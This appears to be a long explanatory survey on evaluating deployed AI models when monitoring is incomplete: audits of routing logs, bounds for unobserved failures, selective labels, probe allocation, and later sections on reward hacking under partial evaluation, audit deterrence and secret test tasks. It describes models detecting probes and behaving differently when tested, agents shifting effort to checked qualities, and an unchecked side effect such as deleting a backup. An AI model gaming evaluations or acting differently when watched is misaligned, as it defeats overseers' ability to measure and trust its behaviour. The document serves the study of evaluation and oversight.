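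A randomised audit deals with the first problem. The evaluator draws requests at random from a type of work, runs them on a chosen model and compares the scores with those in the logs. On LLMRouterBench, a benchmark that records each model's score on every prompt, auditing 35% of the model–work pairs cost about $2.39 and reduced the quality lost through poor assignments from 0.050 to 0.034. Unlimited audits with the same type of correction would have reduced it only to 0.032. The audits brought no improvement where the router had assigned requests at random. Weighting the logs by the router's true probabilities worked about as well as auditing, at no extra cost, but none of the datasets in the study recorded those probabilities.

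Audits scored by the same judge do not fix the second problem, the gap between the recorded score and the outcome of value. Khosravi and Huo measured its effect on records from a video app, treating clicks as the recorded score and likes as the outcome of value. Trusting the logs lost 1.76 likes per thousand requests. Perfectly correcting for selective assignment lost 2.01, because the two errors had partly cancelled out. The 1.76 figure has a standard error of 0.14, so the difference is uncertain, but it shows how removing one bias may expose another.

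They then asked whether the company needs an accurate table. Suppose two equally priced models score 0.80 and 0.77 on a type of work. The first model is certainly better if the judge could favour one over the other by at most 0.02, but either might be better if it could favour one by as much as 0.128.

To test a whole assignment, the evaluator first finds the best one under the table of estimated quality. The evaluator then lowers the quality of every chosen model–work pair and raises that of every other pair, each as far as the assumed error allows, and finds the best assignment again. This altered table is the worst case for the chosen assignment against every rival. If the assignment is still optimal, no table within the assumed error can make another one better, and the evaluator can stop. Otherwise, more evidence could matter for the pairs on which the two solutions differ.

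With an error width of 0.128, only 1 of 210 cases on LLMRouterBench passed, where the cases combine 30 random splits of the data with seven budgets. That width came from clicks and likes in the video app, whereas comparing a language-model judge with human votes gave an even larger width of 0.336. With a width of 0.02, 65 cases would have passed, so the result depends heavily on an error width that the company usually has to assume.

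The test requires no probabilities, so it can show whether another assignment could be better, but not how likely that is or how much the company would gain. Felli and Hazen criticised this weakness. Khosravi and Huo estimated the gain separately. At one budget, average quality was 0.480 when they relied on the raw logs, 0.492 after audits and 0.526 when they used the outcome the company valued. The audits achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, and the rest required better scoring.

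Khosravi and Huo also calculated costs for 150 freelance software-management tasks with real payments. Using the best single model for every task would cost $71,625, counting the payment for each failed task as a loss. Choosing models by their observed success rates would cost $70,625, and choosing them with advance knowledge of each task's outcome would cost $35,625. They attribute the $35,000 gap between the last two figures to missing quality information, but acknowledge that it is only a bound on the value of better information. Even a perfect table of average success rates would not show which individual tasks a model will fail.

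### The prior and the stated losses

To calculate the value of information, an evaluator needs a *prior* (the probability they assign before probing) and a figure for each gain and loss. Changing the prior in the original example changes the value of the ten probes considerably. In each row of the table, the company responds to the number of failures in the best way for that row's prior.

| Prior probability of a bad region | Best choice without probes | Value of perfect information | Value of ten probes |
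|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Keep | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | Keep | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | Keep | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 33% | Either | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 50% | Restrict | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 70% | Restrict | 3.0 | 0 |

The losses matter as much. With the prior at 20%, halving the loss from 30 to 15 reduces the value of the ten probes from 2.4 to 0.4, which is less than they cost. A developer that bears only half of the harm would therefore decline a test that is worthwhile for everyone affected. Doubling the loss from 30 to 60 raises the value to 5.3, but a loss of 200 reduces it to zero, because the loss is then so much larger than the burden of restriction that the company should restrict the region even if all ten probes succeed.

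People who disagree about these figures may still agree on whether to test. At a cost of 0.5 and a loss of 30, the ten probes are worth running for any prior between about 6% and 66%, so an evaluator can report that range instead of defending a single prior. The range holds only if the assumed failure rates for good and bad regions are right and the probes reveal them. If the model detects the probes and fails only 1% of them even in a bad region, the probes are worth nothing because their results don't distinguish bad regions from good ones.

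A prior that is too low can persist, just like a failure rate of zero based on ten lucky long runs. An evaluator who puts the chance of a bad region at 2% will value the ten probes at 0.14 and decline them. One safeguard is a *random share*, a part of the probe budget that the evaluator assigns at random, regardless of the probes' calculated value. Another is to derive bounds on the unobserved behaviour that do not depend on the prior.

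## Estimating sensitivity when much of the behaviour is never observed

An evaluator who doesn't trust any prior can begin with the range of failure rates that the existing records leave possible. Suppose a company monitors 90% of a model's activity, where the model fails 1% of the time, and nobody has scored the other 10%. Then

overall failure rate = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × (failure rate in the unmonitored part).

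The unmonitored rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind for missing outcomes in 1989, according to the review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it.

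### Narrowing the bounds

The range is exactly as wide as the share of missing outcomes, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, so here it spans 10 percentage points. Monitoring the same 90% for longer makes the 1% figure more precise but leaves the width unchanged. The evaluator could instead assume that the unmonitored part also fails 1% of the time, which is a case of treating outcomes as *missing at random*. That gives a single answer, but the paper warns that it may be much less credible. The assumption is hard to believe if the company left those tasks unscored because they were long or difficult. A weaker assumption still narrows the range. If the unmonitored part fails at least as often as the rest, but no more than ten times as often, the overall rate lies between 1% and 1.9%.

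Random probes narrow the range without any such assumption. If the evaluator draws 50 tasks at random from the unmonitored part and none fails, the failure rate there is below about 5.8% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce 50 successes less than 5% of the time. Taking the monitored rate as exact, the upper end of the overall range falls from 10.9% to about 1.5%. Another 50 successes would lower it only to 1.2%. If one of the first 50 tasks had failed, the upper end would be about 1.8%. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the overall rate exceeds 5% could stop if the first six tasks succeed, since that puts the upper end at 4.8%.

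One measure of a region's sensitivity is the width it contributes to the overall range, which is its share of traffic, W, multiplied by the range of failure rates still possible there. After 50 successes, the unmonitored 10% contributes about 0.6 points, whereas an unprobed region with 2% of traffic contributes 2 points, so the next probe narrows the overall range more if it goes to the smaller region. After n successes and no failures, a region's width is roughly 3W/n. The sum of these widths is smallest when n is proportional to √W, so a region with 16 times the traffic of another gets four times as many probes. Unlike Neyman's rule, this allocation requires no guess about spreads, but it is designed for the case where every probe succeeds.

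Bounds without assumptions are of little use when monitoring coverage is very low. In the invented deployment at the start, the company had scored 6,460 of a million tasks, so its records alone are consistent with any failure rate from 0.01% to 99.4%. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. In practice the evaluator has to assume that the scored records are representative of at least some regions. If the evaluator assumes this for both kinds of chat and for tool use, but not for the long runs with their ten records, the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 11.8%. That range includes the true rate of 3.8%, and its width comes entirely from the long runs.

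### Outcomes recorded only where someone looked

People usually score a record because they had a reason to look at it. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, and their standard example is bail. A court testing a tool for predicting reoffending knows what happened to the defendants it released, but it can't know what the detained ones would have done. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also describes the problem in lending, where tests of credit-scoring algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants.

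Doctors have known a version of this problem for decades as *verification bias*. When doctors choose which patients receive the definitive test for a disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It also cites a 2023 study by Corbin and colleagues, who showed that scoring a clinical model only on patients with recorded outcomes can substantially bias estimates of its performance across its intended population.

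Suppose an automated filter flags 5,000 of an AI agent's 100,000 monthly runs, and staff review only those. They find 2,000 failures. Nobody has examined the other 95,000 runs, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%. Another year of reviewing only flagged runs would give a more precise estimate of their 40% failure rate, but no information about the failure rate among unflagged runs.

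Sometimes the model being evaluated determines which outcomes people see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who scores each case with a model and observes the outcome only if the score passes a threshold. Judging a possible replacement model on the accepted cases alone can mislead, because the replacement might accept people whom the old model rejected, and the old records contain no outcomes for them. An agent that hands over to a human only when it is unsure creates a similar gap, because people then see few of the runs on which the agent was confident and wrong.

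Statistical adjustment can help if the records include everything that influenced the selection, but a judge, for example, may notice something in the courtroom that no database contains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial identification results when such unrecorded factors influence selection. To obtain a single value, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded information, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail with selective labels even when no relevant factor is hidden.

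### What a random share identifies

Spending part of the probe budget on randomly chosen tasks satisfies both assumptions by design, because chance alone determines which tasks the evaluator checks and every task it can reach could be selected. In the filtered-runs example, the evaluator could draw 100 of the 95,000 unflagged runs at random. If four had failed, the estimate for the unflagged runs would be about 3,800 failures. The overall failure rate would then be about 5.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The filter would have missed roughly two thirds of all failures, which checking another 100 flagged runs could not have revealed.

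The random share also limits the damage that targeting can do to a weighted estimate. If 10% of the probes go to tasks drawn in proportion to traffic, each region's share of the probes is at least a tenth of its share of traffic, so no result can have a weight above 10, however badly the evaluator targets the rest.

A random share of the probes can easily miss problems in small regions. If the evaluator draws 60 of 600 probes at random in proportion to traffic, a region with 2% of traffic receives none about 30% of the time. Dividing the 60 equally among four regions would guarantee 15 probes in each but make the overall average less precise. The evaluator also cannot draw tasks at random from records that the developer has deleted or never had. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so even random probes may not show how it behaves in deployment.

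### Task types that nobody has seen

To draw tasks at random from a region, the evaluator must know that the region exists. Users may bring tasks that appear nowhere in the operational logs, but the logs can still indicate how common such tasks are. Suppose the evaluator sorts 1,000 sessions by task type and finds 30 types that occur only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the share of future use that belongs to unseen types is

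(types seen exactly once) ÷ (number of sessions) = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%.

This is because a session picked at random from the 1,000 has a 3% chance of being one of the 30, in which case its type doesn't appear among the other 999. The next session has nearly the same chance of being a type not seen in the 1,000, provided that users keep bringing the same mix of tasks. If the developer adds a feature that attracts new uses, the estimate will be too low. Chance can also move it by half a percentage point or more in a sample of this size.

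Combined with the earlier bounds, the estimate implies that unseen task types could contribute between 0 and about 3 percentage points to the overall failure rate. It doesn't show what those tasks are or how often the model fails on them.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to situations with a few observations. They divide a system's use into states x, each with a probability P(x) in deployment, and count how often each state occurs in a sample of n observations. The *blind-spot mass* is the total probability of states that occur fewer than τ times:

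B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over states with fewer than τ observations.

With τ = 1, this is the unseen share that Good–Turing estimates. In the invented deployment, with regions as states, a threshold of 100 scored records gives a blind-spot mass of 20%, made up of tool use and long runs. A threshold of 500 raises it to 40% by adding chat in other languages, which has only 400 records.

The researchers applied the measure to wearable sensor data and hospital records. Their own sensor dataset contained 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, such as walking and falling. A public dataset contained 1,533 five-second recordings of 14 activities by two people. The hospital data covered 275 admissions, which they sorted by diagnosis code. With a threshold of five observations, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both their own sensor data and the hospital admissions, and conclude that most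 real use falls in thinly covered states.

That figure depends heavily on how finely the researchers defined the states. In the public dataset, adding sensor tilt and movement intensity turned 14 states into 78 and increased the blind-spot mass, although the recordings were the same. If every recording counted as its own state, each state would have one observation and the blind-spot mass would be 100%. For the comparison with the hospital data, they divided their sensor data even more finely, so the match at 95% is weak evidence of a general law. They also estimated P(x) by each state's frequency in the sample instead of using the Good–Turing formula. This method can't detect unseen states because it assigns them a probability of zero.

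A system may still work well in a thinly covered state. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into a covered part and a blind part, each weighted by its probability, much like the split of the overall failure rate above. If a model is right 99% of the time in covered states that make up 5% of use, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to almost 100%.

The measure is more useful for comparing regions once an evaluator has fixed the states and added weights for harm. In an illustration with a threshold of 150 recordings, walking had 307 recordings and contributed nothing. Falling forwards and falling backwards, with 122 recordings each and the highest harm weight, contributed more than climbing or descending stairs. A company could use such a ranking to decide which recordings to collect next.

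### How much a set of benchmarks covers

Benchmarks can leave gaps too, even when they contain thousands of questions. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, compares a benchmark score to an X-ray, which reduces a solid body to a flat shadow. The comparison comes from stereology, the mathematics of reconstructing solids from slices or projections. Wang, an independent researcher, first asks how many different things a set of k benchmarks measures. The calculation starts from the correlations between benchmark scores across many models. These yield k eigenvalues λ, which describe how much the scores vary along separate directions, and

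effective dimensions = k² ÷ Σλ².

The number of effective dimensions is 1 if the models' scores all rise and fall together, and k, the number of benchmarks, if the benchmarks are uncorrelated. Among the stronger half of models on three leaderboards with 6 to 12 benchmarks, it was between 2.9 and 4.8. A more varied collection of 31 benchmarks had about 7 effective dimensions. An evaluator will therefore learn little from adding a benchmark that resembles the existing ones.

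Wang then bounds how much two models with the same scores could differ in ability. With d effective dimensions and m benchmarks, the part of this possible difference that benchmarks can reduce shrinks roughly as m^(−1/(d − 1)). Halving it takes 4 times as many benchmarks if d is 3, and 16 times as many if d is 5. Abilities outside the measured directions remain unconstrained, however many benchmarks there are.

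To test how much this matters, Wang randomly split 12 benchmarks into two halves 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model came first in each half. But the leading models have almost equal scores, so small differences between the halves are enough to change the order. The test shows that the rankings are fragile, but it doesn't identify an important ability that the benchmarks miss.

The calculated size of the blind spot is less convincing. Wang reports that it is 26 to 385 times the gap between the two best models on the three leaderboards. But it is also about twice the largest difference that the theory permits between any two models, so in these cases the bound rules nothing out. Effective dimensions also describe differences between models, so if every model fails on the same kind of task, the correlations do not show it. None of the 12 benchmarks measured safety.

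### Substitutes for observation

When observing a region would take too much effort, evaluators may estimate its failure rate indirectly, for example with a surrogate model that predicts the outcomes of probes from features such as the length or language of a task. This method assumes that these features are related to failure in the unobserved region as they are in the scored records. A surrogate trained on chat might predict that long runs fail 3% of the time, because its data include no examples of what goes wrong after hours of work. Its stated uncertainty may be too small for the same reason. Random probes of the region can expose the error. If 8 of 40 randomly chosen long runs fail where the surrogate predicted about one, the evaluator should discard the prediction.

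Automated judges let evaluators score far more records, but evaluators have to know the judges' error rates in the region where they are used. For example, a judge might catch 95% of failures in English chat but only half of those in long runs, while wrongly flagging 2% of successes in both. If 20% of long runs fail, the judge will flag 11.6% of all long runs. An evaluator who corrects this figure with the error rates from English chat will estimate a failure rate of about 10%, half the true value. The judge's verdicts may also vary from one reading to the next. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that the estimate then describes the model and the judge together.

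Human experts can sometimes guess an outcome that nobody observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. It applies standard measures of accuracy to patients whose outcomes are certain and uses experts' guesses for the others. Separating the two groups is worth copying because it lets readers see how much of a result depends on guesswork. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to fill part of the gap. But agreement alone doesn't show that experts are right, because they may share a mistaken belief.

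An evaluator can also reword a familiar task, lengthen it slightly or add a tool, and measure how much the failure rate changes. This gives evidence about a blind spot close to familiar tasks, if behaviour changes gradually between them. Suppose each step of a run fails independently 0.2% of the time. Ten-step tasks then fail 2% of the time, and from a few slightly longer tasks the evaluator could correctly estimate that about a fifth of 100-step runs fail. But if the model starts losing track of its instructions after step 60, no small change to a ten-step task will reveal it.

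Results from an earlier version or a similar model may provide a prior. This assumes that the two models fail on the same tasks, which is least certain for the behaviour that the developer has just changed. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses other models' results more cautiously. For each case, it takes trial results only from models that made the same prediction as the new, untried model, and sorts them by whether their predictive performance implies better or worse outcomes. This gives upper and lower bounds on what the new model would achieve. If no other model made the same prediction, the trials provide no direct evidence for that case.

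### How a small pilot misdirects probes

Rules that allocate more probes to regions where outcomes vary most need an estimate of that variation, which evaluators usually get from a small pilot. If a region's true failure rate is 10%, the model will pass all ten random probes 35% of the time. The estimated spread is then zero, so Neyman's rule allocates no more probes to the region, and the evaluator reports its failure rate as 0% with a standard error of 0. If the region has 20% of the traffic, the overall estimate is 2 points too low, and the reported standard error doesn't reflect this.

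A pilot can also exaggerate the spread. Three failures in ten would suggest a spread of 0.46 instead of the true 0.30, and the evaluator would send too many probes to the region. Those extra probes would correct the estimate, but after a pilot without failures there are no further probes to correct it. If an evaluator repeated the audit many times and measured the region accurately whenever the pilot produced a failure, the average reported failure rate would still be only about 6.5%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

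Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied the same weakness in experiments that compare a treated group with a control group. Researchers use a pilot to estimate the spread of outcomes in each group, then divide the main sample by Neyman's rule. This can at best halve the variance of an even split. It can also increase the variance without limit, because a misleading pilot can leave one group with almost no observations.

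How often the method does worse than an even split depends on the pilot's size and the kind of outcome. With a pilot of 20 and normally distributed outcomes, it does worse if the ratio of the true spreads is between 0.70 and 1.43. The average loss in this range is small. If the spreads are equal, the mean squared error is 2.9% higher than with an even split, which Cai and Rafi consider acceptable given the possible gain. For outcomes with occasional extreme values, the increase was between 17% and 26%.

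Rare failures resemble this second group. Kurtosis measures the weight of extreme values and is 3 for a normal distribution. For an outcome scored 1 for failure and 0 for success, kurtosis is about 8 at a failure rate of 10% and about 48 at 2%. The spread of outcomes in a region with rare failures is therefore hard to estimate from a small pilot.

To see how often the method would help researchers, Cai and Rafi examined the first ten completed experiments in an economics registry, none of which had used it. In nine of them, the spreads in the two groups were mostly so similar that a small pilot would probably not have helped. In the tenth, a study of savings accounts in the Philippines, the spreads differed by as much as a factor of three, but a few very large balances made them hard to estimate. For the main outcomes, a pilot would have needed between about 475 and more than 2,000 people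 to help, and the whole experiment had 1,777.

They suggest moving the estimated allocation part of the way towards an even split. In simulations, the most promising method was to raise the estimated ratio of spreads to a power between 0 and 1. If the pilot estimate is 4 to 1, a power of 0.5 reduces it to 2 to 1, so the first group gets 67% of the sample instead of 80%. They also use an even split whenever the pilot estimate of either spread is zero. For regions of unequal size, the equivalent fallback is proportional allocation.

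The failure is much worse if the evaluator recalculates after each probe and always chooses the region with the largest estimated benefit. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, call this a *plug-in* rule because it treats the current estimates as the truth. They simulated a model whose failure rate ranged from 2% to 35% across five groups of tasks. With budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels, the plug-in rule's mean squared error was 4.7 to 79 times what an evaluator who knew the true spreads would achieve. Dividing the labels equally gave at most 1.5 times that evaluator's error.

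Their remedy, a form of *Thompson sampling*, keeps a probability distribution for each region's variance instead of a single estimate. Before each probe, the evaluator draws one value at random from every distribution, calculates how much a probe in each region would reduce the total variance if the draws were true, and probes the region with the largest reduction. A region with few results has a wide distribution, so the value drawn for it is sometimes high and it gets another probe. If the evaluator starts from a variance of 0.25 and gives that guess the weight of two observations, the distribution after ten successes is centred near 0.05, not zero. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow, and the researchers prove that the allocation approaches Neyman's.

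In the same simulation, posterior sampling's error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. A second test, on online comments, counted a fixed classifier's mistakes as failures and divided the comments into five groups by the classifier's confidence. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the least confident group, posterior sampling gave it 695, and the plug-in rule gave it 1,506. The plug-in rule's error rose from 1.8 times the ideal with 100 labels to 34 times with 2,000, because a larger budget doesn't help a group that the rule has stopped sampling. Equal allocation was never more than 21% worse than the ideal, so posterior sampling was only modestly better than this simple method but far better than the plug-in rule.

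In one of their results, with normally distributed outcomes, a pilot of five observations per group was enough for the plug-in rule to match the ideal, but a pilot of two was not. This could give false reassurance about rare failures, because in a region that fails 2% of the time, five probes will find no failures about 90% of the time.

Pooling results across regions is another way to avoid false zeros. Shen and colleagues tested how to allocate repeated runs on language-model benchmarks. They assumed that the success rates of a benchmark's tasks come from a common distribution and estimated it from all the pilot results, so a task with only successes still had a positive estimated variance. An unpooled plug-in rule, even when tuned in hindsight, reduced the variance of the benchmark score by only 6% to 9% compared with equal repetition. The pooled method also had a lower average error than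 an adapted version of posterior sampling. However, pooling assumes that a region resembles the others, and an unusual blind spot may differ from them.

The value of any such rule depends on how much the regions differ. Kher and colleagues chose prompts one at a time to estimate how many prompts in a benchmark a model handles reliably. On two agent benchmarks, they needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than if they had run every prompt equally often. On a benchmark of harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt, they gained almost nothing.

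Morikawa and colleagues recommend adding a minimum quota for each group, to protect small groups that matter for safety. The quota depends on the failure rate the evaluator wants to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs 29 random probes in a group that fails 10% of the time, and 149 in one that fails 2% of the time.

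## Models of systems that respond to where evaluators look

The allocation rules so far assume that a region's failure rate is the same whether or not anyone checks it. That assumption fails if the system, or the developer training it, can tell what the evaluator scores and gains from doing well on it.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when pay depends on measured results, employees with several tasks move their effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. For example, support staff who are paid for each request they close will close more requests and spend less time explaining to customers what went wrong. A larger bonus makes this worse. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has a good, objective measure of output and staff respond strongly to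 bonuses.

### Effort and evaluation in AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this result to AI agents. *Reward hacking* means achieving a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Their model rests on five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions, such as correctness and security.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
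- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- If the agent can combine tools, pairs of tools create further dimensions, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other.

They also assume that the agent divides its effort (computation, for example) as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort in each. The weights are

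checked dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unchecked dimension: (1 − λ)w,

where w is the dimension's true importance, r is the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the evaluation signal on behaviour. Dividing by w gives the *distortion index*:

D = λr/w + (1 − λ) for a checked dimension, and D = 1 − λ for an unchecked one.

Suppose automatic tests check whether a coding agent's programs are correct, but nobody checks whether they are secure. Both qualities have a true weight of 1, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best division under the true weights is 50/50. If λ is 0.5 and r is 2, the agent's weights are 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 for security. The agent does best by its own weights when an extra unit of effort adds the same weighted quality to either dimension. Because quality is the square root of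 effort, this happens when effort is proportional to the square of the weight. The agent therefore divides its effort in the ratio 2.25 to 0.25, or 90/10.

Correctness rises from 7.1 to 9.5, but total quality falls from 14.1 to 12.6. An evaluator who looked only at the tests would record an improvement of about a third. The shift would occur even if the evaluation didn't overrate correctness. With r equal to the true weight of 1, the division would still be 80/20.

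A new check can also reduce the effort spent on qualities that remain unchecked. If documentation is a third quality, equally important and unchecked, correctness receives 82% of the effort, and security and documentation receive 9% each. Once the evaluator also checks security with an r of 2, correctness and security receive 47% each and documentation receives 5%. Total quality still improves, from 87% to 93% of the best attainable.

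Wang and Huang prove that an unchecked dimension never receives more than the best division of effort would give it. They acknowledge that the loss is smaller when the same effort improves more than one quality, as careful reasoning may improve both correctness and security.

The result applies to regions of use only if they compete for the same resource. A developer with a fixed training budget may neglect the languages that nobody tests. But if every run has its own computing allowance, checking English chat takes no effort away from long unattended runs, so the result gives no reason to expect a shift.

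### Estimating the distortion index

Developers often train agents with a *reward model*, a program that scores outputs. If its inner workings are available, Wang and Huang propose estimating r from its gradient, which shows how much the score changes when one quality changes slightly. Otherwise, they propose perturbation experiments, such as making an answer more polite without changing its facts and measuring how much the score changes. They would estimate w from expert judgments or user studies, and λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

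In Wang and Huang's assessment procedure, a developer lists the quality dimensions, estimates w and r for each, calculates D and ranks the dimensions. The developer then adds monitoring or adjusts the reward where the ranking indicates a high risk. Wang and Huang claim that developers can do all this before deployment.

Estimating λ is the hardest part. It requires knowing how the agent behaves when nobody evaluates it, which the evaluator doesn't know in a blind spot. Switching off a check after release does not show how the agent would have behaved if trained without it, because the effects of training persist. The evaluator also can't separate λ from r by observing effort alone. In the coding example, λ = 2/3 and r = 1 produce the same 90/10 division as λ = 0.5 and r = 2, but D for correctness is then 1 instead of 1.5.

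Wang and Huang claim that a checked dimension receives too much effort whenever its index, D, is above 1 and too little whenever it is below 1. Neither claim holds in general, because D has to be compared with the indices of the other dimensions rather than with 1. Take three equally important dimensions with indices of 1.2, 2 and 0.5. With square-root output, their effort is in the ratio 1.44 to 4 to 0.25. The first receives 25% of the effort, below its ideal share of 33%, even though its index is above 1, because the second draws effort away from it. Conversely, if there are two equally important dimensions, a checked one with an index of 0.9 and an unchecked one with an index of 0.5, the checked one receives 76% of the effort when it should receive half.

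A more basic flaw is that the index can't rank unchecked dimensions, because it gives them all the same value, 1 − λ. In the square-root example, they all lose the same proportion of their ideal effort, but one that is twice as important loses four times as much value. An evaluator would do better to rank unchecked dimensions by importance, which is already an input to the procedure.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also doubts that a single number can rank vulnerability to reward hacking. Wahi compares three ways of optimising against a score: training the model, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompts. The behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring defect lies, so how far a system has moved from its original behaviour can't show which method is most vulnerable.

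Wang and Huang report no experiment, but they propose testing their theory by giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the qualities nobody scores get worse.

### Whether checks can keep up with tools

That test follows from Wang and Huang's claim about coverage. For an agent with T tools, they assume at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact. If α is 0.2, the minimum is 19 dimensions for 10 tools and 1,090 for 100 tools. An evaluator with one check per tool would cover at most 53% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9% with 100. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of that number, and Wang and Huang consider such spending unsustainable.

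This count weights a pair of tools that customers use every day the same as one they use once a year. If most work involves a few pairs, an evaluator could cover most of the traffic by checking those.

The number of unchecked dimensions is not enough to predict the damage from reward hacking, although Wang and Huang also claim that its severity grows without limit as coverage falls. In the square-root example with many equally important dimensions, λ = 0.5 and r = 2, total quality is 11% below the best attainable when half the dimensions are checked and 13% below when a quarter are. The loss is only 2% when 1% are checked, because so few dimensions can draw little effort away from the rest. The loss does grow if the reward becomes more concentrated as coverage falls, reaching 80% when r is 100 on the 1% of checked dimensions.

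One objection is that a single score for the whole task covers every interaction between tools. Wang and Huang reply that a single number gives only one dimension of feedback, so the agent can improve in only one direction while everything else remains uncontrolled.

A single score can depend on every quality. If the score is the sum of correctness and security at their true weights, maximising it produces the ideal 50/50 division. A score covers a quality only if it changes when that quality gets worse. A test of the finished program will usually detect that one tool passed bad data to another, but not that the agent deleted a customer's backup along the way, so the evaluator still needs a separate check for such side effects.

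### Audits that people can anticipate

An evaluator who can't check everything can still make every claim liable to a check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this for fraud in benefits, loans and taxes. In its model, the auditor commits in advance to a probability of checking each kind of claim. Applicants know the probabilities but not whose claim the auditor will check. The model assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

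In the simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the auditor checks a share p of the higher claims, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average and an honest one is worth 1, so applicants gain by lying only if p is below 1/4. The auditor's payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9 at that threshold. Further audits only add cost, and audits of the lower claims are useless because nobody gains by claiming too little.

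With more levels of payment, the auditor checks the more tempting claims more often. If the payments are 1, 2 and 3 and the penalty is the payment plus 1.5, the auditor must check slightly more than 29% of claims for 2 and 44% of claims for 3 to deter all false claims.

The audit probabilities depend on the gain from a false claim and on the penalty. Neyman's rule would fail badly here because it would stop the audits as soon as they deterred everyone, and fraud would become profitable again. The audits would also have little value of information because their results are predictable, even though they deter false claims.

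A fixed budget creates a further difficulty, because the chance of an audit falls as more people claim the higher payment. With 1,000 applicants and a budget of 250 audits or fewer, universal false claiming is an equilibrium whatever policy the auditor adopts. Suppose the budget is 200. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and 40% of them are audited, which is enough to deter fraud, but if everyone claims it, only 20% are audited, which is too few. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Das and colleagues plan for the worse one.

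Das and colleagues also ask whether the auditor should adjust the audit probabilities after seeing how many people made each kind of claim. Adjusting them has no advantage over the best fixed probabilities if each audit has a price, there is no fixed budget, and penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed fee meets the last condition. This result assumes that the auditor already knows how common each type of applicant is, so it gives no reason to avoid sampling in waves to learn unknown failure rates. For an auditor who doesn't know, they provide a method that learns from each round's results, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero.

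The model's assumptions may not hold for AI agents. It assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim, and noisy audits are left to future work. It also relies on penalties. A regulator can fine a developer, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with. A penalty in training or a loss of permissions might serve the same purpose, but only if it changes the agent's behaviour.

### Hiding the evaluation tasks

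A developer can exploit an evaluation without making false claims, by training for the published tasks. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in which neither the evaluator nor the developer knows every task that matters to society. They prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that omits some of these, there are always circumstances in which the model that is best for the developer is not the best for society. Preventing leaks of individual test questions does not help, because the developer can still concentrate on the tested kinds of task.

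One way to discourage a developer from improving only the tested tasks is to draw a task at random from a private collection. Suppose an evaluator has tests in English and Mandarin but none in Cantonese. If it publishes the list, the developer has no incentive to improve the model's Cantonese, but if the list is secret, a developer who thinks Cantonese might be tested has reason to train for it. Secrecy can improve performance on tasks the evaluator doesn't know about, but only while the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

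Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B × TV. B is the largest possible difference in performance between two models on one task. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the share of probability that would have to move for the developer's beliefs about the test to match the true importance of the tasks. Two models' average performance can't differ by more than B, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

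Each round of testing also reveals something about the task collection. If the evaluator draws k tasks per round from a collection of F tasks, the bound after t rounds becomes 4B × kt/(kt + F). With 400 tasks and four per round, it exceeds B after 34 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Drawing fewer tasks per round reveals less each time but makes the scores noisier.

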